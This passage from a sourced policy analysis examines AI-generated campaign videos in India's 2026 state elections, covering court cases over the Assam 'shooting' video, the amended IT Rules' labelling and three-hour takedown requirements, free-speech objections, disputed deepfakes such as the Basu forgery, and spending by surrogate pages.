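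On 26 February the High Court took up the petitions, which covered Sarma's speeches as well as the video, according to IANS's *Gauhati HC issues notice to Assam CM Sarma over 'Miya' remarks*. The judges asked Sarma and the national and state governments to respond, but declined to bar him from making such statements in the meantime. They said that "a normal restraint" would apply while the case was pending, NewsDrum reported. Nobody seems to have enforced this restraint. On 21 April, after Assam had voted, the petitioners' lawyer gave the court a note of further remarks Sarma had made in March and April. The court again declined to restrict his speeches and gave him four more weeks to reply, according to Scroll's *Assam CM continued to make ‘religiously provocative’ comments despite HC notice*.

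Sarma replied in late May, after winning another term. He argued that the petitioners had relied on photocopied news reports with isolated lines from his interviews, which could distort his meaning, and he asked for full transcripts or recordings (Upadhyay, 2026, *'Hate Speech' PILs*). He also asked the court to dismiss the petitions, because the police were already investigating and the Supreme Court had recently found existing criminal law adequate for hate speech. His affidavit cited one case still open at Guwahati's Dispur police station, NE Now (2026) reported. The police had closed another complaint after finding no offence they could pursue. The judges asked for transcripts of the speeches and scheduled the next hearing for 6 August. No ruling seems to have followed.

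Sarma has a fair point about the interviews, since a single sentence can mislead without the question that prompted it. The point is much weaker for an 18-second video, which a judge can watch in full. But the court may never rule on the video separately, because the petitioners combined it with months of speeches.

### Whether viewers could tell

Wadud's claim that the videos are obviously invented is convincing for the Pandabeshwar ones. Nobody who knows *Sholay* would think Tewari had really become a bandit. But the BJP supporters' version also contained an allegation about welfare payments, which viewers could believe even if they recognised that the scene was invented.

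Other videos were much harder to recognise as AI. In the shooting video, apparently real footage of Sarma alternated with invented targets, so a viewer who spotted AI in one shot still would not know whether the next was real. The West Bengal BJP's "mini Pakistan" reel of Firhad Hakim was closer to forgery than to a cartoon. People also missed clearer signs of AI, such as the Gemini watermark on the picture of Modi with coconuts.

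The clearest counterexample comes from outside the campaign. In November 2025, after a car explosion killed 15 people in Delhi, an AI video spread through WhatsApp groups in northern India. It showed Muslim men in lab coats preparing ricin, a poison, supposedly to contaminate vegetable markets and kill Hindus. Chowdhury calls it "sharp, clinical, and convincing", and it had no watermark or disclosure. A pro-BJP Facebook page posted a similar video, but nobody has shown that a party made the WhatsApp version. The episode shows that by the time the campaign began, nobody could safely assume that viewers would recognise AI video, though it doesn't show that official party reels fooled people.

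The parties' behaviour also undermines the claim. Goswami told Bellingcat that the BJP had posted no AI-generated photos of Gogoi, because it "does not stoop so low", although Gogoi was one of the two men in the shooting video. He could not plausibly have denied this if the AI was obvious enough to need no label. The Sentinel's *AI-Driven Disinformation Enters Assam's Election Battlefield for the First Time* (2026) reports that the BJP and Congress in Assam also accused each other of using AI to fake or alter images in a dispute over passport documents. They would have had little to argue about if everyone could see which images were real.

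Nobody seems to have surveyed voters in these states about which campaign videos they thought were real. Journalists and party workers are poor substitutes because they look at such material all day and expect to find AI in it. Some of the videos are obviously AI-generated, but for now the parties can't use that defence for all of them.

### When the message is the objection

Several critics objected to the shooting video for reasons that did not depend on anyone believing Sarma had shot two men. Owaisi's complaint was about enmity between religious communities, so adding "AI-generated" to every frame would not have answered it. Ali herself called the clip AI-generated in the statement objecting to it. Congress described it on X as a call to "mass violence and genocide". The Indian Express and The Telegraph published editorials arguing that even deleting it did little to undo the damage,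 according to Newslaundry's *‘Deletion can’t be end of matter’* (2026).

A commentary in The Quint argues that AI gives politicians "a new visual vocabulary of hate", because they can use it to depict fears they could previously only talk about. Joyojeet Pal, who studies misinformation at the University of Michigan, told Bellingcat that Indian politicians no longer worry about whether the pictures look real. Pal thinks voters care more about whether a video fits what they already believe. Sam Gregory, the director of WITNESS, made a similar point to Chowdhury, saying that people often share divisive AI content because it serves their political goals, "not because they're fooled". If so, disclosing the use of AI can answer a charge of deception without preventing most of the harm.

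BJP leaders answer the objection differently, saying that they criticise illegal immigration and not a religion. Sarma said this about his January remarks after the activist Harsh Mander complained to the police in Delhi. Migration from Bangladesh is a legitimate election issue, and it drove a mass movement in Assam in the late 1970s, long before the BJP governed the state. A party can campaign for border controls with AI pictures as fairly as with posters.

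The Assam videos don't fit that description, though. One put Gogoi, an Indian member of parliament who says he is Hindu, in a skullcap and showed Sarma firing at him. The September film, "Assam without BJP", ended with a warning that the state would become 90% Muslim, a figure that includes Muslims who aren't migrants. Muslims already made up over 34% of Assam's population in the 2011 census, including indigenous Assamese and Hindi-speaking Muslims, according to ThePrint's *Beef, borders & bigotry* (2025). Rahul Verma of the Centre for Policy Research, a Delhi think tank, told ThePrint that the BJP claims to be addressing illegal migration but often focuses on Muslim migration. Even with Sarma's idea of labelling the two men "Bangladeshis", the video would still have shown them in skullcaps.

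Wadud's claim that the content was decent therefore matters more than his claim that the AI was obvious. Bellingcat's December count partly supports the first claim, since it found no hate speech in Congress's AI posts, but it did not cover whether the accusations in those posts were true.

### What a label would cost a party

If everyone can already see that a video is artificial, labelling it should do the party almost no harm, because the label tells viewers nothing new. If the label would make the video less effective, some viewers had presumably been taking it as real. The claim that the AI is obvious is therefore a weak reason for leaving the label off, whatever the law says about obviously artificial videos.

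There are innocent reasons to dislike labels. The Election Commission's label takes up much of a phone screen and could spoil a joke. A party might also fear that viewers will read "AI-generated" as "false", even on a video about a welfare scheme that exists. And a volunteer making a Gabbar Singh clip may never have heard of the rule. These are decent arguments for a smaller label or clearer wording, but they are less convincing from a major party's social media team. The shooting video had room for at least four slogans, so a label would have fit. Congress in Assam labelled a few of its AI posts in December, so it evidently knew how, and it is hard to see why it left the rest unlabelled.

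Congress, Trinamool and the BJP all complained to the authorities about their opponents' AI videos, and all three had posted unlabelled AI material of their own. Trinamool is most open to a charge of hypocrisy, because its complaint relied on the Commission's labelling advisory and Bellingcat had found no labels on the party's own AI posts. The charge is weaker against Congress, whose complaint about the shooting video concerned violence and enmity.

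The BJP complained even though its spokesmen have been relaxed about AI, and the police have sometimes taken altered videos of its leaders very seriously. In May 2024 the Delhi police, who report to Shah's ministry, arrested Arun Reddy, who ran a Congress-linked account, over a video that falsely showed Shah promising to abolish reservations, India's quotas for disadvantaged groups. A party can have a justified complaint even if it has broken the same rule, but strict enforcement would have caught all three parties. That may be why they asked for action against particular videos rather than a check of everyone's accounts.

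## The free-speech case against the rules

The monitors complained about videos that stayed up. Digital-rights groups and many lawyers worry more about what will come down. They accept that deepfakes are a problem, but they expect the February 2026 amendment to sweep up lawful political speech, especially satire. They also expect it to miss much of the deception, because detection tools are unreliable and real footage with a false caption doesn't count as synthetic. Their main argument is about the three-hour deadline for obeying a takedown order:

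1. Three hours is too short for a platform to judge whether a post is unlawful.
2. A platform that wrongly leaves a post up can lose safe harbour, while one that wrongly removes a post risks almost nothing.
3. A platform that can't judge a post in time will therefore remove it.
4. Satire and political commentary need the most judgement, so platforms will remove a lot of both.

The claim about liability is the strongest of these, and the claim about time is weaker than it looks.

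### Time, liability and who decides

Akash Karmakar, a partner at the law firm Panag & Babu, told Reuters that removal within three hours was "practically impossible", as The Quint reported. In NPR's *India cracks down on satirists* (2026), he called the deadline "the most aggressive timeline for any jurisdiction in the world". Supreme Court Observer's *Tick, tock, takedown*, a legal analysis, lists parody of public figures, remixed news and commentary during elections as posts that could become too risky to host.

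The number of orders does not by itself make review impossible. Officials sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses for takedown between March and July 2026, according to government figures in Alt News' *Meta bans posts by Indian Youth Congress, Aam Aadmi Party* (2026). That is nearly 2,000 a day, or about 240 in an average three hours, across all platforms. If each took a lawyer 15 minutes, 20 lawyers on duty around the clock could review them all. Orders presumably arrive in bursts and in many languages, and a small company has no lawyers working overnight. Meta could easily afford 20 lawyers, but it has little reason to hire them.

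Lopsided liability encourages platforms to remove posts, since they can lose safe harbour for ignoring an order but not, as Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026) explains, for removing a post. In December 2025, the Delhi police sent Meta notices about two AI videos from Congress that showed Modi with the billionaire Gautam Adani. Meta blocked both in India, disclosing that they broke none of its own standards but that it would risk losing safe harbour if it refused, according to Scroll's *Two AI videos by Congress showing PM Modi with Gautam Adani restricted*. The deadline was then 36 hours, so restoring that limit would not necessarily prevent similar blocks.

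By April 2026 Meta may have stopped making such decisions one at a time. The Wire's *India Now Among Countries Where Facebook, Instagram Can Automatically Restrict Content* reports that a company source told The Hindu that India was now among the countries where the two platforms "automatically restrict content, at scale". Meta acknowledges in *How we assess reports of content violating local law* that some countries' laws oblige it to do this, but does not name them. If software acts on the orders, a longer deadline would change nothing unless Meta also brought back human review.

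In *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court largely confined platforms' duty to remove posts to cases where a court or the government orders them to, rather than expecting platforms to judge legality themselves. The amendment still requires an order, so Supreme Court Observer goes a little far in arguing that the three-hour limit "inverts" this framework. *From draft to notification* (2026), an opinion piece in The Week, argues more convincingly that the framework formally survives but the shorter deadline changes how it works in practice. A platform's lawyers could use the earlier 36-hour limit to query a doubtful order or go to court, but with only three hours, the officer who signed the order may be the only person who considers whether the post is lawful.

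Critics say less about the two-hour limit on private complaints of impersonation, although their argument fits it better, because no official has reviewed the post and the platform has to decide alone. In September 2026, a realistic AI video showed Kerala's chief minister, V. D. Satheesan, dancing with electricity workers during a power shortage. The original post had an AI disclaimer and drew millions of views, according to Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced*. Satheesan joked about the video, but if he had complained, Instagram would have had two hours to decide whether it was impersonation or satire, which none of the amendment's exemptions mentions.

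### Notice and appeal

A wrongful removal would matter less if the user who posted the material could quickly get it reversed. But the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital-rights group in Delhi, objects that this user often never receives the removal order or a hearing. Its statement appears in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026).

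During the consultation, the video-rights group WITNESS asked that, except in cases of child abuse or non-consensual intimate images, platforms notify users before removing a post, give them time to contest the decision, and publish removal totals and error rates. MeitY adopted none of these safeguards, according to WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026). WITNESS points out that appeals over election posts have to be fast, because restoring a satirical video after the count does little good. It also fears that officials could have genuine footage removed on the grounds that it might be synthetic.

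Much of this secrecy is older than the amendment. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government block content through confidential orders. Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026) reports that X told users whose posts it had blocked under this section that it was "unable to provide additional information due to legal restrictions". Users who don't know the reasons for a block have very little to appeal against. The amendment sped up a parallel system of orders but did not fix this problem in either system.

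### Filtering before publication

WITNESS and the IFF object that the duty to block prohibited synthetic content with "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" covers content that breaks any Indian law, not just the most serious offences. A filter can recognise a known image of child abuse by matching it against a database, but it can't tell whether an AI video of a minister taking a bribe is defamatory, because that depends on whether the minister took one.

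WITNESS would limit filtering to categories such as known child abuse material. It would not yet filter even intimate images, because software can't reliably determine whether the people shown consented. The word "reasonable" in the rules gives platforms some protection, since a company could argue that no reasonable tool detects defamation. A cautious company might still block anything that pairs a politician's face with a crime.

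Nobody has publicly shown that a filter blocked a lawful video in these elections, but that is weak evidence that it didn't happen. WITNESS notes that the rules don't require anyone to tell users about a blocked upload, and fact-checkers can't find a video that never appears.

### Disclosing a user's identity

Platforms must now warn users that if they break the rules on synthetic content, their identity can be disclosed to a victim who complains. The IFF reads this as requiring disclosure, while WITNESS reads it as permitting it. WITNESS's reading seems closer to the text, because the clause applies only "in accordance with applicable law". Under either reading, it is unclear whether the complainant needs a court order first.

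There is a good case for some disclosure. A woman whose face is used in a sexual deepfake can't sue the person responsible without knowing who they are. Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* presents the provision as a limit, subject to due process, on how far anonymity can shield people who misuse AI. But a chief minister can also claim to be a victim, and the anonymous person who mocked the chief minister may have good reason to fear the police. WITNESS wants a judge to authorise any disclosure and the user to be told beforehand. This would add some delay, but the victim could have the video removed in the meantime.

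The clause might have helped the monitors, because a complaint from someone depicted on Politooons, the most-viewed account in DAHRD's Assam count, might reveal who runs it. No such disclosure from the campaign seems to have become public.

### The consultation dispute

MeitY's draft of October 2025 lacked the three-hour deadline and, according to WITNESS, the filtering duty and the identity clause, so the public could not comment on the parts that critics now dislike most. MediaNama (2026), a news site that covers technology policy, filed a request under India's Right to Information Act for any correspondence about the deadline between MeitY and companies or other ministries. It also asked whether the law ministry had considered if the provision was legal. MeitY's answer, if it gave one, does not seem to be public.

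Industry associations also wanted a consultation. On 25 February, five days after the rules took effect, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, told companies at a closed meeting that there would be no extensions. He argued that the October draft had given them enough warning to begin changing their products, MediaNama reports. That is a fair argument about labels, which were in the draft, but it doesn't apply to the deadline.

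Consultation seems to have improved the parts of the rules it covered. WITNESS calls the narrower definition of synthetic content and the removal of the 10% label "genuine improvements". The lack of consultation on the three-hour limit doesn't prove that the limit is wrong, but in a consultation somebody would probably have raised the obvious objections before it became law.

MeitY released a further draft, on online news and current affairs, during the 2026 campaign. The IFF complained that the ministry was still not following the government's own 2014 consultation policy, according to The Federal's *IT rules amendment*.

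### What came down around the elections

Several removals of satire and criticism have been documented, though few happened during the campaign. The Siasat Daily's *Govt orders mass takedown of social media posts criticising, mocking PM Modi* (2026), drawing on The Hindu, describes a wave of removals in February and early March. Reporters Without Borders' *India* describes a later case.

| Material | When | Made with AI | Source of the order |
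|---|---|---|---|
| Two Congress videos of Modi and Adani | December 2025 | Yes | Delhi police |
| Two animated satires of Modi by The Wire | February 2026 | Not reported | Government |
| Nine satirical posts, by Congress's count | By early March 2026 | Yes, according to Congress | Not reported |
| Two cartoons by Satish Acharya | March 2026 | Apparently not | MeitY |
| A news video about a Google data centre | May 2026 | No | Government or police |

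All five cases fall outside the campaign period of 15 March to 29 April. Most of the orders in the February wave also seem to have used Section 69A, but the three-hour deadline falls under Section 79(3)(b). The removals therefore support the fear that officials will suppress satire of Modi, but they don't show that the amendment made such suppression worse. The data-centre case is the clearest use of Section 79(3)(b). The journalists received no explanation, and the same video stayed up on YouTube.

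The two clearest removals during the campaign were in Kerala, and neither involved AI. One was of posts about the Election Commission letter with the BJP seal, and the other was of part of Satheesan's interview. X also withheld several parody accounts that spring, and later blocked posts by Mohammed Zubair, a co-founder of Alt News, according to The Wire's *Fresh Govt Takedown Orders on Facebook, X Target Mohammed Zubair*. Zubair said the blocked posts had corrected misleading videos from West Bengal. Nobody has shown that the order to block them was connected with the election.

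Meta restricted more than 22,000 posts under court orders about AI content on local politicians, according to The News Minute's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*. This is the largest figure for political AI content, but it is unclear how many of the posts were forgeries and how many were jokes. The restrictions probably predate 2026, since a Meta employee said that year's data was still to come. A judge had at least considered these cases, which is the safeguard critics ask for.

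SFLC.in's *Event Note* (2026) reports that participants in a consultation on 24 April said the deadline was already affecting platforms' decisions. They were well placed to know, but their statements are weaker evidence than a documented case of a platform removing a lawful election video because it had three hours instead of 36.

### The court cases

The main litigation concerns Sahyog, the home ministry portal that officials use to send removal notices. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) criticises the portal for letting many agencies and state governments issue notices "with little transparency and even fewer safeguards". X argues that Section 79(3)(b) gives officials no power to order removals. It says the section only describes when a platform loses safe harbour, and that a government that wants to block a post must use Section 69A and follow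 its safeguards.

The Karnataka High Court rejected X's petition in September 2025. Justice M. Nagaprasanna held that social media could not be left in "a state of anarchic freedom", according to Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground*. X appealed, and on 10 March 2026 the court asked the central government to respond (South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government's response on X Corp's petition* (2026)). DigiPub, an association of digital news publishers, also appealed.

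The comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani filed separate petitions in the Bombay High Court on 4 February (Mahajani, 2026, *Kunal Kamra And Senior Advocate Haresh Jagtiani Move Bombay HC*). They want the court to dismantle Sahyog and strike down an earlier change to the rule on takedown orders. Their petitions, like X's, did not begin as a challenge to the February amendment, which MeitY notified six days after Kamra and Jagtiani filed.

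On 22 July the Supreme Court stayed all four cases while it considered the government's request to take them over, and set 10 August for the government's opponents to respond (Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). The Bombay court adjourned its two cases indefinitely on 11 September (Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*). The stay did not apply to the portal, so officials could keep sending notices. The Supreme Court does not seem to have ruled on the transfer or the portal by early December, and no court seems to have decided whether the February amendment is valid.

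Other judges have pushed platforms towards Sahyog. The Gujarat High Court directed X to join it, apparently in a public-interest case about deepfakes, and X asked the court on 14 August to modify the direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In October the Supreme Court, dealing with child abuse material, said it expected "much more" from the portal than it could yet do (Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026)). The court could still forbid the portal's use against cartoons, but its remark is unlikely to have encouraged X.

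### The government's reply

The government says it shortened the deadline "to expedite action against unlawful content", according to News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026). If an officer orders a platform to remove a deepfake at 8 p.m. the day before a vote, the platform must now do so by 11 p.m. Under the old limit, it could lawfully have left the deepfake up until 8 a.m. the day after the vote. This is a very good reason for a short deadline in the last days of a campaign, but a weaker reason to apply the same deadline to every kind of post all year.

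Officials also stress that only a court or an authorised officer can trigger the three-hour limit, so a rival party can't do it with a complaint. A judge's order is a real check, but an officer's is less of one when the post mocks the government that employs the officer. State governments sent about 82% of the 298,000 addresses. Various parties run the states, so the BJP isn't the only party with the power to demand removals, but that does little to protect people who mock their own chief minister.

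The government adds that most of the unlawful content its cybercrime centre reports involves financial fraud, child abuse or offences against women and children. The centre sent 51,000 web addresses between March and July, about a sixth of the total. The government has not said what kind of content was at the 244,000 addresses the states sent, which would include most removals of local political satire.

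The exemption for routine editing addresses an early worry that journalists would have to label a video as synthetic after brightening it or blurring a face. It does not help satirists, because their purpose is to change what the picture means. Krishnan called the rules "a reaffirmation of democratic stewardship". According to ANI's *Centre Moves to Tighten IT Rules, Seeks Industry Feedback*, he also denied in April that MeitY wanted to suppress dissent, though he was speaking about the later draft.

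### Too much removal or too little

Critics fear that platforms will remove too much, while monitors found hostile AI videos still online weeks later. Both can easily be right, because a platform acts quickly when an official sends an order and has little reason to act without one. What gets removed therefore depends largely on what officials choose to report. That would leave a governing party's videos up and take its critics' cartoons down, even if nobody at the platform took sides.

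The remedies that monitors and free-speech critics want are also partly compatible. The monitors complain most often about missing labels, and adding a label leaves the video online. WITNESS supports marking synthetic media and objects mainly to how India does it. The two sides disagree more over hateful videos, such as those DAHRD found in Assam and wanted platforms to take down. Any power fast enough to remove those videos before a vote could also remove The Wire's satires of Modi, and a right of appeal would slow both kinds of removal. Alt News has been on both sides of this disagreement, documenting the BJP's AI videos in West Bengal and criticising Meta for acting on government orders without independently reviewing them.

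## Which campaign videos had to carry a label

Many of the unlabelled AI videos from these elections did not need a label. Whether a label was compulsory depended on when the video was posted, how real it looked and who posted it. A party that posted an AI reel about its manifesto on Instagram in April had to label it, even if it was harmless. But the BJP's Assam unit probably did not have to label the most notorious video, in which Himanta Biswa Sarma appeared to shoot at Muslim men, because it posted the video before the requirement applied.

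### The tests of date, content and publisher

Platforms had no legal duty to label AI videos before 20 February, when the amended IT Rules took effect. The platforms' main duty applies at upload, so on a plain reading they did not have to label videos already posted. But if someone uploaded an old clip again in April, the rules covered the new post.

The start date for parties is less certain. The Election Commission issued its labelling advisory in October 2025, and Business Today reports that it was to "remain enforceable through all general and bye-elections until further orders". A party can argue that this wording applies only during elections, and that the elections began only when the Commission announced the schedule on 15 March. The Commission could reply that parties start campaigning months before an announcement, and that the advisory covers anything "used or disseminated for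 campaigning purposes", as The Morung Express quotes it. The party's argument seems stronger, because the Commission's authority comes from its control over elections and its Model Code also takes effect at the announcement. But the question hasn't been settled, so an unlabelled party video from before 15 March is at most an arguable breach.

The IT Rules require a label only on synthetic video that appears real, while the Commission's rule has no such condition. SCC Online's *Elections 2026* (2026) summarises the Commission's April instructions as covering all "AI-generated or digitally altered campaign material". Read literally, this wording covers every poster with a retouched photo of the candidate's face. The October wording, "synthetically generated or AI-altered", is narrower and probably closer to what the Commission meant.

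The Election Commission's instructions apply to parties, candidates and their representatives, according to The Statesman's *ECI tightens digital poll oversight, cracks down on misleading AI content*, so whether they cover a video depends on who publishes it. A platform has the same duty whoever uploads the video.

It is easier to show that a party broke its rule than that a platform did, because a party normally knows how it made its own video, while a platform can miss an AI video despite a reasonable check.

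### Three videos from before the campaign

The BJP's Assam unit posted the shooting video on 7 February, 13 days before the amendment took effect and 36 days before the Model Code did. The party deleted it within days, so there was no post left to label when the new rules began.

The video of C. N. Annadurai, the DMK's founder, who died in 1969, is even older. Sources disagree about which party made it. The Observation Post's *The Ballot in the Machine* (2026) places it in DMK promotional material in March 2026, but NDTV's *DMK's Annadurai 'Endorses' Vijay In AI Video, DMK Says 'Cheap Tactic'* (2025) reported in September 2025 that Vijay's TVK had released it. In the two-and-a-half-minute video, the recreated Annadurai compares Vijay's young supporters to his own in 1967, accuses the leaders who inherited his party of working for their sons, and ends with "let the TVK win". A DMK spokesman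 called it a deepfake.

NDTV's account is almost certainly right. NDTV covered the release as it happened and quoted the DMK's complaint, and the DMK had no reason to circulate a video of its founder attacking its leaders. The Observation Post cites The Federal for its version, but The Federal's *AI-driven political campaigns heat up Tamil Nadu 2026 election battle* also describes the clip as an endorsement of Vijay. The confusion may come from a second video. Lokmat Times' *CM Stalin pays tribute to DMK founder Annadurai with AI-generated video* reports that M. K. Stalin, the DMK's leader, marked Annadurai's birth anniversary by sharing an AI tribute to him.

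The TVK released its video in September, a month before the October advisory and five months before the amended IT Rules took effect. The Commission had already told parties in January 2025 to label AI campaign material, but in September Tamil Nadu had no election under way and the TVK was not yet a recognised party. If the video had no label, it would be hard to call that a breach.

The third case is less clear-cut. On 10 March the BJP's youth wing in West Bengal posted its "Evil Queen" video, which borrows from the Bengali folk tales of Dakshinaranjan Mitra Majumder. Alt News describes Mamata Banerjee, as the queen, replacing Bengali culture. Rice pudding turns into sewai, a vermicelli dish. *Jol*, the Bengali Hindu word for water, becomes *pani*, the Bengali Muslim word. Men in dhotis turn into bearded men in lungis. At the end, the queen and her supporters flee across a barbed-wire border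 into Bangladesh.

By then the IT Rules had covered AI video for 18 days, but hardly anyone would mistake this video for a recording of a real event, so the platform probably had no duty to label it. A lifelike depiction of Banerjee would make that less certain. The Commission's rule covers unrealistic videos as well as realistic ones, and a party's youth wing counts as part of the party for most purposes. The BJP's best defence is that the Model Code would not take effect for another five days. If the youth wing had posted the video again on 16 March, the video would have needed a label.

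### Official posts during the campaign

The AI manifesto films that WebQoof found on official BJP, Congress and DMK accounts are the simplest cases. Parties usually publish manifestos in the last weeks before a vote, so these films almost certainly went up after 15 March. All three are recognised parties, and the Commission's advisory has no exception for cheerful or accurate videos, so the missing labels were clear breaches.

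Whether platforms also had to label the films depends on how realistic the films looked. An animated film about a welfare scheme is outside the IT Rules, but a lifelike one may be covered even if it shows no real people. MeitY's FAQ, *IT (Intermediary Guidelines & Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, gives a realistic "virtual human speaking as a real person" as an example of synthetic content.

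Congress had at least two such virtual humans. Rakkamma, a young woman, appeared in daily reels about welfare in Tamil Nadu and attacked the BJP-led national government. Pudhuvai Thatha complained about Puducherry's ambulances and the BJP's unkept promises on healthcare. The Federal does not report whether the reels had labels. If the reels were lifelike and appeared during the campaign, Congress and the platforms both had to label them, whether or not their claims were true.

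On 10 April, the BJP's main West Bengal account posted a video of a woman whose sari turns into a hijab when she votes for Trinamool. The party had to label the video because it was made with AI and posted during the campaign. The platform probably did not have to, because viewers were unlikely to mistake the change of clothes for a real event.

The video of 2 April, in which men in skullcaps set fire to Hindu homes, is harder to classify under the IT Rules. Its caption refers to the "victims of Murshidabad anti Hindu riots", so the BJP could call it a reconstruction of real violence. MeitY lists realistic reconstructions of events as synthetic content, which normally needs a label, but lists fabricated recordings of riots among the material that platforms must try to prevent. The video could fit either description, but the Commission required the BJP to label it in both cases.

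Alt News doesn't record whether these two posts had labels. They probably didn't, since Bellingcat found no labels on any of the same branch's AI posts in December, but it would be worth checking the originals before filing a complaint.

In Tamil Nadu, the DMK and TVK produced AI clips and memes almost daily, according to The Federal. The DMK and the TVK's candidates had to label those they posted after 15 March. Because the TVK was an unrecognised party, it could argue that its party accounts were exempt until the Commission's note of 19 April, four days before the state voted.

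### The Basu forgery

The video of Bratya Basu, West Bengal's education minister, was an AI-generated fake. It lasts 36 seconds and imitates a "Tehalka TV" news bulletin about a leaked sting operation. Basu appears to take money from an unidentified person, smile and sign a document. Alt News (2026) could not find any channel with that logo, and noticed that the channel's name was in Hindi while the ticker was in Bengali. Basu's thumb also vanishes briefly, and his fingers blend into a notebook page.

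Das (2026), in *AI Video Shared As WB Edu Minister Bratya Basu Taking Bribe*, reports that the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a partner of BOOM, tested the video with SynthID, which identified it as made with Google's AI. Two audio detectors also classified the sound as synthetic.

An X user posted the video on 27 April. Agnimitra Paul, the BJP's candidate in Asansol South, shared it on 28 April, the day before the second phase of voting. She wrote of "allegations" and asked for an impartial investigation. BOOM published its fact-check at 6:40 that evening.

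The video falsely showed a real person committing a crime and was likely to deceive, so under the IT Rules it was content that platforms must try to keep off their services, and a label was not really the issue. On the wording of the Commission's advisory, Paul's post was a clear breach, because she was a candidate sharing a synthetic video for campaigning and neither fact-check mentions a label. Paul may have believed the video, and nobody has shown that she knew it was fake or who made it. That would be a decent argument against a heavy penalty, but the advisory makes no exception for a candidate who is fooled.

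The post went up the day before the vote, so it may also have broken the silence-period rule, which is unrelated to AI.

### The disputed Kabir recording

The Humayun Kabir recording clearly meets the date and publisher tests for a label, but nobody can say whether it meets the content test. Kabir, a former Trinamool legislator, had founded his own party and allied it with Asaduddin Owaisi's AIMIM, which also seeks Muslim votes. Trinamool played the recording at a press meeting on 9 April, according to ThePrint's *Political row in Bengal over Humayun Kabir video* (2026). In it, Kabir seems to discuss a deal with the BJP, worth 10 billion rupees (over $100 million), to split the Muslim vote.

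Kabir said AI had generated the video and the BJP denied any deal, but AIMIM still left the alliance. On 17 April Kabir asked the Calcutta High Court to order an investigation into who had made and circulated the clip, according to Telangana Today's *Bengal polls* (2026). Banerjee had already told a rally that the man in the clip "had himself acknowledged its authenticity", Deccan Herald's *Mamata alleges BJP 'struck Rs 1,000-crore deal' to unseat TMC from power* (2026) reports. Telangana Today also reports that Kabir gave conflicting statements about whether the video was genuine.

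Sarkar and Mittal write that later scrutiny suggested AI editing in portions of the video, while parts of the underlying footage appeared authentic. They don't identify who examined it, and nobody seems to have published a forensic report. The legal answer depends on what the editing did:

- If Trinamool played an unaltered recording, it needed no label.
- If someone used AI only to reduce background noise, the IT Rules exempt the change as routine editing. The Commission's rule might still require the words "Digitally Enhanced".
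- If AI changed what Kabir said about the money, the video belongs with the Basu forgery, and platforms had to try to keep it off their services.

A rule that relies on parties to label their own videos works badly here. Trinamool insisted that the recording was real, so the party would not have marked it "AI-Generated" on Kabir's word, and the label would have been false if the recording was genuine.

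### Surrogate pages and their advertising

The Commission's labelling rule applies to a surrogate page, one that promotes a party without declaring a link to it, only if someone can show that the people running it represent the campaign. Otherwise, if the page posts a realistic AI video, the platform must label it, but the page has no duty to the Commission. If the video is obviously artificial, nobody has to label it. Many of the AI accounts in Assam gave no ownership details, according to BOOM's *The Reel Election* (2026), so officials could not easily have shown a link.

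Advertising records give some idea of how large this channel was. *High Turnout, Higher Ad Spend* (Rizwan, 2026) uses Facebook's public ad library to total the spending in West Bengal, and *Assam Polls Ad Spend* (Rizwan, 2026) does the same for Assam.

| State and period | BJP's state page | Main rival's page | Highest-spending surrogate page |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Bengal, 23 March to 21 April | over 38 million rupees | Trinamool, about 8.7 million | Banglar Gorbo Mamata, over 5.1 million |
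| Assam, 8 March to 6 April | nearly 30 million rupees | Congress, over 8.9 million | Monot Rakhibo Axom'e, over 300,000 |

In West Bengal, surrogate pages mattered more to Trinamool than its own page, at least in paid Facebook advertising. Fourteen of the pages that Rizwan names as supporting Banerjee or her nephew Abhishek together spent about 12 million rupees. The BJP relied mainly on its official page and at least 64 constituency pages, although undeclared pages such as Bengal Updates also favoured it.

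These sums cover all advertising, not just AI video. Rizwan identifies AI content on only one of the larger West Bengal pages, Mir Jafar Suvendu. The page spent over 650,000 rupees and compared the BJP's Suvendu Adhikari to an 18th-century general whose name is synonymous with treachery. The figures also leave out spending on Google. exchange4media's *West Bengal polls* reports that the two parties and their associated networks spent about 316 million rupees across Google and Meta between 15 March and 27 April, nearly three-quarters of it on Google. A page can also reach a huge audience without being a big advertiser. Politooons, the Instagram account with 40 million views, isn't among the leading Assam advertisers that Rizwan lists.

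The operators of some surrogate pages are known. I-PAC, a political consultancy working with Trinamool, ran Banglar Gorbo Mamata and at least eight other pages that bought advertising. The Commission could reasonably treat a party's consultants as campaign representatives and require labels on their AI videos, but it could not reasonably treat a fan who runs a meme page the same way.

By contrast, the Commission in March applied its pre-certification rule for paid adverts to individuals and organisations as well as parties and candidates, according to News On AIR's *EC mandates pre certification of political ads on electronic and digital media* (2026). In Tamil Nadu, recognised parties and candidates had to apply for certification three days ahead and everyone else seven days ahead, Deccan Chronicle reports. It isn't known whether any of these surrogate pages applied.

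The approval rule achieves little once a campaign has paid for its audience, as the Assam pages show. Four meme pages linked to a network called Brahmaputra Bulletin spent 30,000 to 35,000 rupees each, mostly on material favouring the BJP. Rizwan describes an AI video from these pages that showed Gaurav Gogoi in a skullcap. After BOOM reported several AI adverts in Assam to Meta, the adverts stopped running, but the videos stayed on the pages as ordinary posts, which need no certificate.

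Several pages that leaned towards Congress, including Axom New Wave and Assam Force, ran labelled AI videos with captions such as "BJP is finished in Assam". Rizwan doesn't say whether the pages or Meta added the labels. If the pages did, some undeclared supporters were labelling their videos even though the Commission required this only of the parties.

### A dancing chief minister and the status of satire

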